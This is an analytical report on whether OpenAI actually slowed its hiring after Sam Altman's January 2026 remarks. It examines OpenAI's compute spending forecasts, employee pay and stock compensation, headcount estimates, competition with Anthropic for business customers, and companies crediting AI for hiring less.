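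Friar quickly retreated and clarified that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its own commitments, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI* (Bort, 2025). Altman's post about the $1.4 trillion followed the next day. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", Reuters' Arsheeya Bajwa reported.

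Altman said OpenAI had talked to the government about loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, but not for the data centres included in the $1.4 trillion. He considered the factories a matter of national industrial policy. He also thought governments could build computing centres of their own, provided that the public received the benefits, The Decoder reports.

He gave his fullest defence of the spending in the same post. He expected annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. According to CIOL, he named business customers, consumer devices, robots, scientific research and the sale of spare computing capacity as sources of this growth. Several of these businesses barely existed at the time.

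Revenue has so far grown about as fast as Altman needed. OpenAI expected roughly $36 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure, and in December it forecast about $105 billion for 2027, close to the number he had given Gerstner. But revenue would have to grow by an average of 67% a year to get from $36 billion in 2026 to $280 billion in 2030.

Tunguz's estimate of spending in 2030, $295 billion, is more than all the revenue OpenAI forecast in February for that year. He also calculated that OpenAI would need $577 billion of revenue in 2029 to pay for its computing and keep its target profit margin. That figure is probably too high, because he treated all computing as a cost of serving customers, but OpenAI uses a lot of it for research. Gerstner's question was still fair, because the largest payments would come in years for which OpenAI could offer only forecasts.

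### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

*OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported the $600 billion plan on 20 February 2026, less than four weeks after the town hall. Futurism called it a "massive downshift" to well under half of the original commitment. If OpenAI had really cut its plans by $800 billion that month, Altman's remark on hiring would look like part of a wider retreat.

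But Altman's $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033, while the $600 billion stops at 2030. Most of the difference comes from leaving out the last three years, when OpenAI expected to spend the most. Tunguz's yearly estimates, made before anyone spoke of a cut, add up to $650 billion by the end of 2030.

| Date | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Altman) | $1.4 trillion | eight years | commitments OpenAI was "looking at" |
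| November 2025 (Tunguz) | $650 billion | to 2030 | deals with seven suppliers |
| November 2025 (HSBC) | $792 billion | to 2030 | cloud computing and AI infrastructure |
| February 2026 (told to investors) | $600 billion | to 2030 | planned spending on compute |
| February 2026 (OpenAI's forecasts) | $665 billion | to 2030 | running and training AI |
| July 2026 (people familiar with the plans) | $750 billion | to 2030 | planned spending on compute |
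| July 2026 (OpenAI presentation) | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | compute and infrastructure |
| November 2026 (Bernstein) | $614 billion | to 2030 | disclosed contracts, if all run on time |

The February plan was 8% lower than Tunguz's estimate and 24% lower than HSBC's. The $665 billion in the forecasts that The Information described that month is slightly higher than Tunguz's figure. So OpenAI may have trimmed its plans for the years to 2030, but there is no good evidence that it halved them. The announcement didn't settle what would happen to the spending planned for after 2030.

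In April, *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026) gave another $600 billion figure, this time for the spending commitments OpenAI had made in 2025. This is probably the value of the contracts OpenAI signed that year, since its four cloud deals came to about $610 billion. Some of those contracts run past 2030, so the figure may differ from what OpenAI planned to spend by then.

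### The Texas and UK projects

In early March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their main Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They had negotiated at length over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta then considered leasing the space.

The expansion would have added 0.6 gigawatts, or about $30 billion of computing at $50 billion per gigawatt. That is 5% of the $600 billion plan. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) reports that Sachin Katti, who ran OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said the company would expand at other sites instead. The Information found that OpenAI had turned down the extra space several weeks earlier and that demand for AI computing wasn't cooling. OpenAI saved little or nothing if it did move the capacity elsewhere.

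On 9 April OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale in north-east England. It blamed electricity prices and regulation. Electricity for British industry cost more than four times the American level, and Britain had not settled whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) treated the pause as an exception for one country, but added that companies often become more careful with money before a stock-market listing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) said more generally that OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before a listing.

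This was a real reduction, at least for a time, but a small one. Stargate UK would have started with about 8,000 chips and might have grown to 31,000, while OpenAI's deal with Amazon alone covered hundreds of thousands.

### The argument inside OpenAI, and the increase

The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 April that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Quartz adds that board members had begun to examine the data-centre deals more closely and had questioned Altman's drive for still more computing while growth was slowing.

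Altman and Friar called this "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". In the remarks Reuters quotes, they deny disagreeing with each other but don't deny that OpenAI had missed the targets or that the board had asked questions. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, according to Fortune (2026), about 10% below the billion that OpenAI had wanted by the end of 2025.

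The Journal's report is the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders themselves worried about the commitments. But Friar was reportedly concerned about contracts that would fall due later, and the report came out three months after Altman announced slower hiring, so it doesn't show what she or the board thought in January.

Whatever doubts the board had, OpenAI raised its forecast for compute spending by 2030 from $600 billion to about $750 billion in July. It did so to give its models an edge while companies competed for scarce computing, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Newspapers were still using the $750 billion figure in the autumn. It covers the same kind of spending and ends in the same year as the $600 billion figure from February, so the forecast did rise by 25%.

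New contracts explain much of it. OpenAI had added $100 billion to its Amazon deal, though some of that will fall after 2030. It also announced a data centre in Georgia that could cost more than $30 billion and would receive 3.2 gigawatts of power between 2028 and 2032, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*. Even then, someone familiar with OpenAI's figures told the New York Times in September that the company felt very short of computing power.

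In a presentation that same July, OpenAI put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that part of the rise since February may come from including infrastructure. OpenAI was forecasting $750 billion for compute that month, so the wider definition may account for the other $106 billion.

In the presentation, OpenAI also lowered its forecast for cash burn between 2026 and 2030 to $278 billion, from $305 billion in its May forecast, even though it planned to build more. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI had also raised its revenue forecast for 2030 to $350 billion.

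Bernstein's lower estimate in November covered only the contracts that companies had disclosed, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI had cut its plans again. Moerdler added up those contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI's forecast was $136 billion higher than his total. The difference could be spending under undisclosed contracts, or spending that OpenAI had planned but not yet promised. OpenAI could drop spending it hadn't promised without breaking a contract.

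The $150 billion increase in July, like the higher cash-burn forecast early in the year, suggests that OpenAI wasn't cutting back for lack of money. But it may have wanted to limit hiring so that it could spend more on chips.

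## Could hiring fewer people have saved enough to matter?

If Altman wanted to hire fewer people so that OpenAI could buy more chips, the savings would not have bought many. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees in March 2026 to 8,000 by the end of the year. Hiring none of those roughly 3,500 people would have saved about $1.75 billion a year, assuming each cost $500,000 in salary and benefits. A gigawatt of computing costs about $50 billion, so a year's savings would have paid for 0.035 gigawatts, less than 0.2% of the 20 gigawatts the company had arranged by October 2025.

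The $500,000 excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which are worth about three times as much, so whether payroll looks small or large depends on whether you count them.

### What an OpenAI employee costs

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when it had roughly 4,000 employees. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* (Jin, Rattner and Olson, 2025), which used financial data that OpenAI had shown investors. Adjusted for inflation, the average was more than seven times Google's in 2003, the year before Google went public. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), published in Fortune, repeats the figure but credits the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation.

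The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary provide a better check. It employed 110 people on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Of this, £168 million was stock-based compensation, or about £1.5 million per person. At $1.32 to the pound, that is $2 million, a third more than the Journal's average.

The two figures are more consistent than they seem. The Journal's average corresponds to about $6 billion of stock divided by OpenAI's year-end headcount. But OpenAI had only about 3,000 employees in mid-2025, and dividing by that number also gives $2 million. So $1.5 million is, if anything, a little low for a full year's work by an average employee.

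Cash pay is harder to determine. American companies must state a base salary when they apply for visas for foreign workers. *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an online table of these applications, gives a median of $310,000 for OpenAI's 155 records from 2025. According to dev.ua's *How much OpenAI pays AI researchers, engineers, and other key IT professionals*, research scientists' salaries reached $685,000, while customer-success staff, who help clients use the products, earned $165,000 to $240,000. These figures exclude bonuses.

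*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, adds 40% to the $310,000 for benefits, for a total of $434,000. It also cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. OpenAI had about 1,000 employees in May that year and 1,700 in September, so the average salary was probably between $410,000 and $700,000. The assumption of $500,000 fits both estimates.

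The British staff earned far more in cash, about £794,000 (just over $1 million) each. That average probably includes bonuses, and London is OpenAI's largest research office outside the United States, so it is a poor guide to what a new salesperson or accountant would cost.

The British accounts also show that much of the growth in payroll came from higher pay. Staff costs there were £60.7 million in 2024, and IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, gives an average of £1.1 million per person that year, implying about 55 employees. In 2025 the subsidiary doubled its staff and roughly doubled its spending per employee, so its staff costs might have doubled even without new hires.

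### What 3,500 fewer employees would have saved

In early 2026 OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash that year. The table compares this with a full year's cash pay for 3,500 people.

| Assumed cash cost per person | Basis | Cost of 3,500 people | Share of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310,000 | median salary, no benefits | $1.1 billion | 4% |
| $434,000 | Epoch AI's estimate | $1.5 billion | 6% |
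| $500,000 | assumption used here | $1.75 billion | 7% |
| $700,000 | high estimate for 2024 | $2.5 billion | 10% |
| $1.05 million | British average for 2025 | $3.7 billion | 15% |

Even 7% overstates what OpenAI could have saved in the first year. If the 3,500 people had joined evenly over twelve months, OpenAI would have paid each of them for six months on average, or $875 million in total. Altman had also ruled out a freeze, so OpenAI would have saved only part of that. Hiring half as many people would have saved about $440 million, less than 2% of the expected cash burn.

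Even hiring nobody would have extended OpenAI's runway only slightly. If its early 2026 forecasts of cash burn included the 3,500 hires, its $40 billion would have lasted about nine days longer without them.

These savings figures also leave out any money the new employees would have earned for the company. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $3 million for each person it employed at the end of the year. A new salesperson wouldn't necessarily bring in that much, but one who cost $400,000 and won $1 million of profitable business would leave OpenAI with more cash.

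The saving would have been much larger if OpenAI had otherwise kept tripling its staff every year. It would have had 12,000 employees at the end of 2026 and 36,000 a year later, and those 36,000 would have cost $18 billion a year in cash. But before the town hall, OpenAI was adding only about 150 people a month, far below that pace.

### The Microsoft bill

Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. Zitron found a breakdown of the charges by purpose in the leaked accounts.

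| 2025 | OpenAI's total cost | Charged by Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| Total | $34 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

A year of cash pay for 3,500 people would have covered 37 days of this $17.2 billion bill. Not all of the bill was for computing. OpenAI had agreed to give Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Sevilla and colleagues, which would be about $2.6 billion in 2025. If the bill includes that payment, Microsoft charged about $14.6 billion for everything else. OpenAI also covered some of the bill with computing credits, and it still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

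In cash alone, OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and burned $8 billion, so it must have spent about $21 billion. Paying an average of 3,000 people $500,000 each would account for $1.5 billion of that, or 7%. Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* cites OpenAI's 2024 projections, in which training and running models took 60% to 80% of each year's spending, not counting stock.

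Compute costs were also rising by more than a hiring slowdown could offset. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that running OpenAI's models cost $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. That $5.7 billion increase is more than three times the yearly cash cost of 3,500 employees.

So OpenAI can't have slowed hiring because it needed to save on salaries to stay solvent. But someone who thinks money was the reason could argue that cash pay is the wrong measure.

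### Would fewer researchers have needed fewer chips?

A new AI researcher needs chips for experiments, and the chips can cost far more than the researcher's salary. No one has published a figure for OpenAI's compute per researcher. Zitron thinks Microsoft's $10.59 billion research charge was mostly for training models. Divided among 3,000 employees, the charge comes to $3.5 million each, seven times the assumed cash pay. If only a third of the staff did research, it would be more than $10 million per researcher.

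If each of 3,500 new employees had added $3.5 million a year in compute costs, OpenAI would have spent another $12 billion a year, about half of its expected cash burn. In that case, slower hiring would have been one of the best ways to save money.

But this average doesn't measure how much one more person adds to spending. Lawyers and salespeople don't train models, and OpenAI would have paid for its largest training runs whether or not it hired another researcher. It was also short of chips. If a company has ten researchers sharing 100 rented chips and hires an eleventh, its chip bill stays the same, and each researcher gets about nine chips instead of ten.

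In that situation, hiring fewer researchers doesn't reduce spending on compute, but it leaves more compute for each of them. That may be a good reason to hire slowly, because if chips limit research, each new researcher adds less than the last. But the same reason would apply to a company with unlimited cash that couldn't get more chips.

### A cost OpenAI could change quickly

OpenAI could slow hiring within a month, but could not renegotiate a data-centre contract nearly as fast. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) describes about $665 billion of its computing purchases through 2030 as non-cancellable. That is probably too strong, because OpenAI had forecast spending the same amount on running and training its models, and most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. Still, a finance chief who wanted lower costs within months would naturally look at hiring.

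This explains why a company might start with hiring, but it doesn't make the savings any larger. Cutting OpenAI's $32 billion training budget for 2026 by less than 3% would have saved as much in the first year as hiring none of the 3,500 people, provided its contracts let it use less computing. OpenAI would have had to give up some experiments, but hiring nobody has drawbacks too.

### Would investors have noticed?

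Altman might have cared more about how slower hiring looked than about what it saved. Investors sometimes treat control of small costs as evidence that managers will control large ones. TechSpot argues that the cost of AI was already affecting decisions at OpenAI, such as the closure of Sora, but it doesn't mention hiring.

But the remark was a weak signal to investors. Altman gave no target, so nobody could check whether he had kept his word. The savings were also relatively small. Employing 3,500 more people over 2026 and 2027 would have cost about $2.6 billion in cash, less than a tenth of the $30 billion that OpenAI added to its forecast of cash burn for those two years.

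OpenAI was also paying its staff generously. In August 2025 it gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. Later that year it told employees that they would no longer have to work there for six months before receiving any of their shares. Jin and colleagues thought the change might push pay up further.

OpenAI may have had little choice but to pay its researchers so much. Meta had hired more than 20 people away from it and had offered some researchers at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that has to match such offers to keep its best researchers may try to limit how many other people it employs. But the British accounts suggest that higher pay per person was adding at least as much to costs as new hiring.

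OpenAI's shareholders seem to have wanted faster growth more than lower costs. Some were disappointed by its results for the second quarter of 2026 because they had expected it to close the gap with Anthropic sooner, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Altman's remark may still have appealed to such investors, because a company that grows quickly with few employees helps advertise AI that replaces labour.

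### Shares and the reported loss

Payroll looks much larger when it includes stock-based compensation. Adding an average of $1.5 million in stock to $500,000 in cash per employee brings the cost of 3,500 employees to $7 billion a year. Because $5.25 billion of this isn't cash, the total should be compared with OpenAI's operating loss, which was $20.9 billion in 2025. Payroll would be about a third of that loss.

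That estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI gives its largest awards to top researchers and engineers, and most new employees would get less. In summer 2025, the company told investors it expected stock-based compensation to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That sum had to cover new employees and larger awards to existing ones. Adding $1.75 billion of cash pay suggests that a complete hiring freeze would have saved less than $5 billion a year. That is still up to 23% of the 2025 operating loss, enough for investors to notice.

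The forecast seems to have been roughly right. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $12.3 billion including stock-based compensation, according to CBINEWS, and its adjusted loss was $10.1 billion. If stock-based compensation accounts for the difference, it cost $2.2 billion that quarter. At that rate, it would cost nearly $9 billion a year, $3 billion more than in 2025.

New shares also dilute the existing owners' stakes, but OpenAI was worth so much that the owners lost little. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, $5.25 billion of stock for new employees would have been 0.6% of the company, while the investors in that month's $122 billion round were due to receive about 14%. Jin and colleagues write that OpenAI was diluting its owners' stakes "at a rapid clip", which was true by the standards of other technology companies. Its stock awards equalled 46% of its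 revenue, against an average of about 6% at 18 large ones in the year before they went public.

Dilution is therefore a weak reason to have slowed hiring. The effect on reported losses is a better one, because the public would see OpenAI's operating loss after a stock-market listing, and that loss includes the cost of paying staff in stock. In 2025, staff cost about $7.5 billion including stock, which was 22% of OpenAI's total costs, while staff accounted for 7% of its cash spending.

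OpenAI had an easier way to make its loss look smaller than by hiring fewer people. It could emphasize an adjusted figure that excluded stock-based compensation, as it did with investors in 2026 and as Anthropic had done before. Public companies must also report the full loss, but many shareholders judge them mainly on the adjusted figure.

The financial explanation is therefore credible if Altman was preparing OpenAI's accounts for public shareholders, but not if he was trying to make its cash last longer. Preparing the accounts would have become less urgent by September, when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He cited concerns about AI safety, Ingham reports, though critics suspected that the company's finances had played a part.

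## Did OpenAI's hiring slow down after January 2026?

Hiring probably sped up. On 21 March 2026, less than eight weeks after the town hall, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The plan required adding about 370 people a month, compared with about 150 before Altman spoke. The latest headcounts date from the summer and vary widely, but the more believable ones suggest OpenAI was growing fast.

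### The March plan

The Financial Times cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan. Other outlets repeated the story without adding sources. Palyekar wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the story and that OpenAI had not immediately replied. An OpenAI spokesman did talk to the Financial Times, but in the remarks other outlets quote, he disputes a figure about Anthropic's sales and doesn't deny the hiring plan. If the report had been badly wrong, he would probably have said so.

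OpenAI had also leased another office in San Francisco, bringing its space in the city to more than a million square feet, according to Tetley. The lease is better evidence than the target because OpenAI would still have to pay rent if it changed its hiring plans.

Most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI also wanted more specialists for what insiders called "technical ambassadorship". TechSpot explains that they would work inside customers' organisations and help them adopt AI, an approach that the software company Palantir made popular. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents into a company's everyday work, which requires developers to work at the customer's site.

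PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude* gives the planned pace as around 12 new employees a day. That fits the target only if weekends count, since adding 3,500 people over the 285 days left in the year means 12.3 a day. Hiring 12 per working day would have added only about 2,400 people, for a total of 6,900. OpenAI would also have to replace people who left, so if a tenth of the staff left each year (a hypothetical rate), it would need to hire about 14 people a day.

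### Anthropic's lead among new business customers

OpenAI wanted these people largely because Anthropic was winning business customers. The best-known evidence came from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate credit cards and manages expenses, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. In February 2026, 24.4% of businesses on Ramp paid for Anthropic's products, up from about 4% a year earlier, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. OpenAI's share fell by 1.5%, the largest monthly drop Ramp had recorded for any AI company. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI.

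News outlets reported this last figure inconsistently. Winning 70% of contests means winning 2.3 times as often as the other side. The Financial Times reported three times as often, which would mean winning 75%. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* says businesses were "70 percent more likely" to choose Anthropic, which would mean winning 63%. Futurism applied the comparison to business customers in general, although more businesses on Ramp were still paying OpenAI than Anthropic that month.

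OpenAI's spokesman called it "insane" to work out market share from Ramp's data, because large companies don't pay for multimillion-dollar contracts by credit card. He was right that the data reveal little about large companies, but they can still show that OpenAI was losing new customers among smaller ones. Simo had told staff that same month that Anthropic's gains were a "wake-up call".

Anthropic passed OpenAI in adoption among all businesses on Ramp in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Anthropic led by nearly 44% to nearly 40% in July, though OpenAI had begun to grow faster. So the pressure behind the March plan lasted into July.

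### How many people worked at OpenAI

The published headcounts around and after the town hall range from 3,000 to 10,000.

| Date | Employees | Source | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | more than 3,000 | The Information | probably out of date |
| Late 2025 | roughly 4,000 | Wall Street Journal | fairly good |
| 21 March 2026 | about 4,500 | Financial Times, two unnamed people | fairly good |
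| 26 March 2026 | roughly 4,500 | The Information | agrees, but may not be independent |
| June 2026 | 10,021 | Revelio Labs | poor |
| July 2026 | 7,000 | Workforce.ai, shown on TrueUp | rough, probably too high |
| 16 July 2026 | roughly 4,500 | The Information | probably out of date |

The Information's chart of OpenAI's leaders includes a headcount, which was the same in the 16 July version as in the March version. The journalists probably updated the names but not the headcount, since OpenAI is unlikely to have stopped growing for almost four months while advertising more than 700 jobs. The headcount in the November version also seems to have been out of date.

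Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives the highest estimate. Revelio sells workforce data, but it describes OpenAI as a financial services company, and its figure of 2,811 employees for 2023 is more than three times the 770 others reported for that November.

The July estimate is more useful. TrueUp, a website that tracks technology jobs, showed 7,000 employees, up 90% in twelve months. That implies OpenAI had about 3,700 people in July 2025, but the engineer Calvin French-Owen's account suggests it had only a little over 3,000. TrueUp therefore probably overcounted, perhaps by including contractors or former staff. But if it overcounted by a similar proportion in both years, its growth rate could still be about right. Growth of 90% from 3,000 gives 5,700 employees in July 2026, compared with about 5,900 under the March plan.

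That close match is partly luck, since a starting figure of 3,200 would give nearly 6,100. TrueUp's own numbers are also inconsistent. It lists OpenAI's value per employee as $100 million, which at a valuation of $852 billion implies about 8,500 employees. Still, unless the tracker's growth rate is badly wrong, OpenAI was hiring much faster in the spring and summer of 2026 than it had the year before.

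### Slower in percent, faster in people

Altman said OpenAI would slow down "how quickly we grow", which could mean the percentage rate or the number of people added. The table below compares whole years using approximate year-end headcounts. The 2024 figure assumes steady hiring between September 2024, when OpenAI had 1,700 employees, and May 2025, when it had 3,000.

| Year | Employees at start | Employees at end | People added | Growth |
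|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 800 | 2,200 | 1,400 | 175% |
| 2025 | 2,200 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 2026, at the 2025 pace | 4,000 | 5,800 | 1,800 | 45% |
| 2026, as planned in March | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 100% |

OpenAI could have hired as many people in 2026 as in 2025 and still have cut its percentage growth almost in half. If it finished 2026 with between 5,800 and about 7,300 employees, it would have added more people than the year before but grown by a smaller percentage, so Altman's remark would be true of the growth rate but not of the number of people added.

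If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, it would be hard to say that hiring slowed, whether measured by percentage growth or by the number of people added. The percentages are uncertain, but if OpenAI had 4,200 employees at the end of 2025, its headcount grew 91% that year and would grow 90% in 2026. The number of people added would roughly double on any reasonable estimate. If OpenAI really had 5,700 employees by July, it had added nearly as many people in about seven months as in all of 2025.

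### Whom OpenAI was hiring

TrueUp counted 728 open jobs at OpenAI in July.

| Type of job | Open jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 287 | 39% |
| Business operations and programme management | 89 | 12% |
| Artificial intelligence | 73 | 10% |
| Marketing and growth | 60 | 8% |
| Sales engineering | 51 | 7% |
| All others | 168 | 23% |

Software engineers were the largest group by far. This fits poorly with Altman's explanation. AI had helped OpenAI's staff most with programming, so if it reduced the company's need for any employees in 2026, those employees should have been programmers.

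The number of openings had barely changed by 21 August, when *OpenAI hiring trends*, from the small job-board tracker FirstIn, counted 749 across 33 teams. But job listings are a poor measure of hiring, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none. FirstIn also found an advertisement for a safety researcher that OpenAI had first posted more than three years earlier. The listings show that OpenAI was still recruiting widely in late summer, but not how quickly it was hiring.

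OpenAI also took on staff by buying companies. In March it agreed to buy Promptfoo, which tests AI agents for security problems, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers. Both are startups, so they can't account for much of the planned growth of 3,500 employees.

OpenAI recruited heavily for senior roles serving business customers. By June it had hired the marketing chief of ServiceNow, a large business software company, and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. It also kept competing for researchers. Ruoming Pang left Meta for OpenAI in February, seven months after Meta hired him with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reports that OpenAI recruited another prominent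 researcher, Noam Shazeer, from Google in June and hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team.

Denise Dresser, who became OpenAI's first chief revenue officer in December 2025, announced her departure after about eight months, in the same week as Lightcap, the former chief operating officer. Her departure doesn't suggest that OpenAI was giving up on sales. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately replaced her with Dali Rajic, previously president of the security company Wiz. It also reports, citing an internal memo, that annualised revenue from business customers grew by 32% in July alone.

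OpenAI made its clearest public statement about staffing in late July, when it announced that it would more than triple its Dublin workforce, to 350. The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) says the new staff would work in research, engineering and business operations. Dublin would account for only about 7% of the growth planned in March, but the announcement shows that OpenAI was planning rapid growth there in both technical and business jobs six months after the town hall.

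### What each explanation predicted

If Altman slowed hiring to save money, OpenAI should have waited for new investment and then started hiring again. The order of events fits this well. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February, a month after the town hall and three weeks before the Financial Times reported the hiring plan.

However, there is no sign of the pause in OpenAI's headcount, which grew from roughly 4,000 at the end of 2025 to about 4,500 in the third week of March. That is nearly 190 a month, slightly more than before. Many of those people would have accepted their offers before the town hall, so a brief slowdown in February could have gone unnoticed, but it would have saved almost no money. Altman was also negotiating with investors by January and had reason to expect their money soon.

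OpenAI was under much more financial pressure in autumn 2026, so that period would be a better test of this explanation. But the headcounts and job listings above are all too early to show whether hiring dropped then.

Efficiency should have led to lasting restraint in hiring, since AI kept improving through the year. In September, OpenAI said its researchers were each using about $600 of AI tokens a day and shipping more code than ever (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000, almost a third of the $500,000 assumed earlier for an employee's annual salary and benefits. The heaviest users, at more than $7,000 a day, would cost over $1.75 million a year.

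These figures show that OpenAI thought AI was worth a lot to its researchers, but not that it was using AI instead of people. The March plan suggests that it wanted more of both.

Without AI, OpenAI might have needed even more people, since its work was also growing quickly. Revenue per employee is a crude test of this, because it should rise faster once AI does more of the work.

| Year | Revenue | Employees at year-end | Revenue per employee |
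|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | 2,200 | $1.7 million |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 4,000 | $3.3 million |
| 2026, as forecast and planned | $36 billion | 8,000 | $4.5 million |

Revenue per employee nearly doubled in 2025, when AI agents were only starting to be useful, and would rise by less than 40% in 2026. These figures don't support the idea that AI let OpenAI earn each dollar with fewer people, though many other things affect revenue, and employees hired in November have had little time to contribute to it.

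If competition was the reason for the slowdown, OpenAI would be expected to shift its hiring towards sales and customer support. The March plan fits this best, because it included technical ambassadors and aimed to raise business customers' share of revenue from about 40% to half by the end of the year. The executive hires also fit. The job listings fit less well, as marketing and sales engineering together made up only 15% of them, and without a similar breakdown from 2025 it's impossible to say whether that share had risen.

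Competition explains the March plan well, but it does little to explain what Altman said in January. Anthropic was already gaining business customers quickly by then, which gave OpenAI a reason to hire more people.

### Why Altman might have said it anyway

OpenAI may have changed its mind. Someone with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that after the unexpected success of coding models like Anthropic's, OpenAI "all of a sudden" had "kind of rotated on its axis". Anthropic was reportedly adding about $1 billion to its annualised revenue every week from January, TechSpot writes, and OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp fell in February. Altman could reasonably have planned in January to hire slowly and dropped the plan by March. But OpenAI had leased its new office by 21 March, and a company needs time to decide on thousands of new jobs and find space for them, so some of this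 planning had probably begun by the time Altman spoke.

Altman might also have been thinking only of some jobs, in which case OpenAI could have hired fewer people for those and many more for others, such as sales. He might have meant routine work that AI could soon take over, such as answering customers' emails, though he didn't say so. It's less plausible that he meant programming. In the same answer he described the new interview test, which would suit programmers best, but engineering was among the main areas for growth in the March plan, and software engineers were the largest group in the July listings.

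The simplest explanation is that slower hiring was never a firm policy. Altman gave no target when he answered the question, and later reports on OpenAI's staffing don't mention any instruction to managers. He may have meant slower than in the year OpenAI tripled its staff. Doubling to 8,000 might have seemed restrained to him compared with tripling again to 12,000, but few people who heard "dramatically slow down" would have taken it to mean doubling.

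Futurism said that the March plan, if confirmed, would be a striking counterexample to the idea that AI means companies no longer need human staff. Altman doesn't seem to have explained publicly how the plan fitted with what he said in January.

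## When companies credit AI for hiring less, how often is it the reason?

Less than a month after the town hall, Altman said some companies were AI washing, or crediting AI for decisions that have other causes. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him on layoffs, since AI seems to explain few of them. AI is a more believable reason for not hiring, but much of the evidence for that comes from Anthropic, which, like OpenAI, sells AI.

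AI is the real reason a company hires less if the company would have hired more without it. If Larkspur, the invented AI tutor company, can't afford ten planned hires and announces that software will do their work, it is AI washing. If it has the money but holds off because it expects software to do the work soon, AI is the real reason, even if the software later turns out not to be good enough. Altman gave a forecast of this kind as his reason, so although OpenAI's rapid hiring afterwards may show that he was wrong, it doesn't show that he was insincere.

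### Why companies credit AI

Investors usually prefer to hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or is short of money. In January 2026, the research firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were trying to make layoffs look better by crediting AI, which "conveys a more positive message to investors", Fortune (2026) reported.

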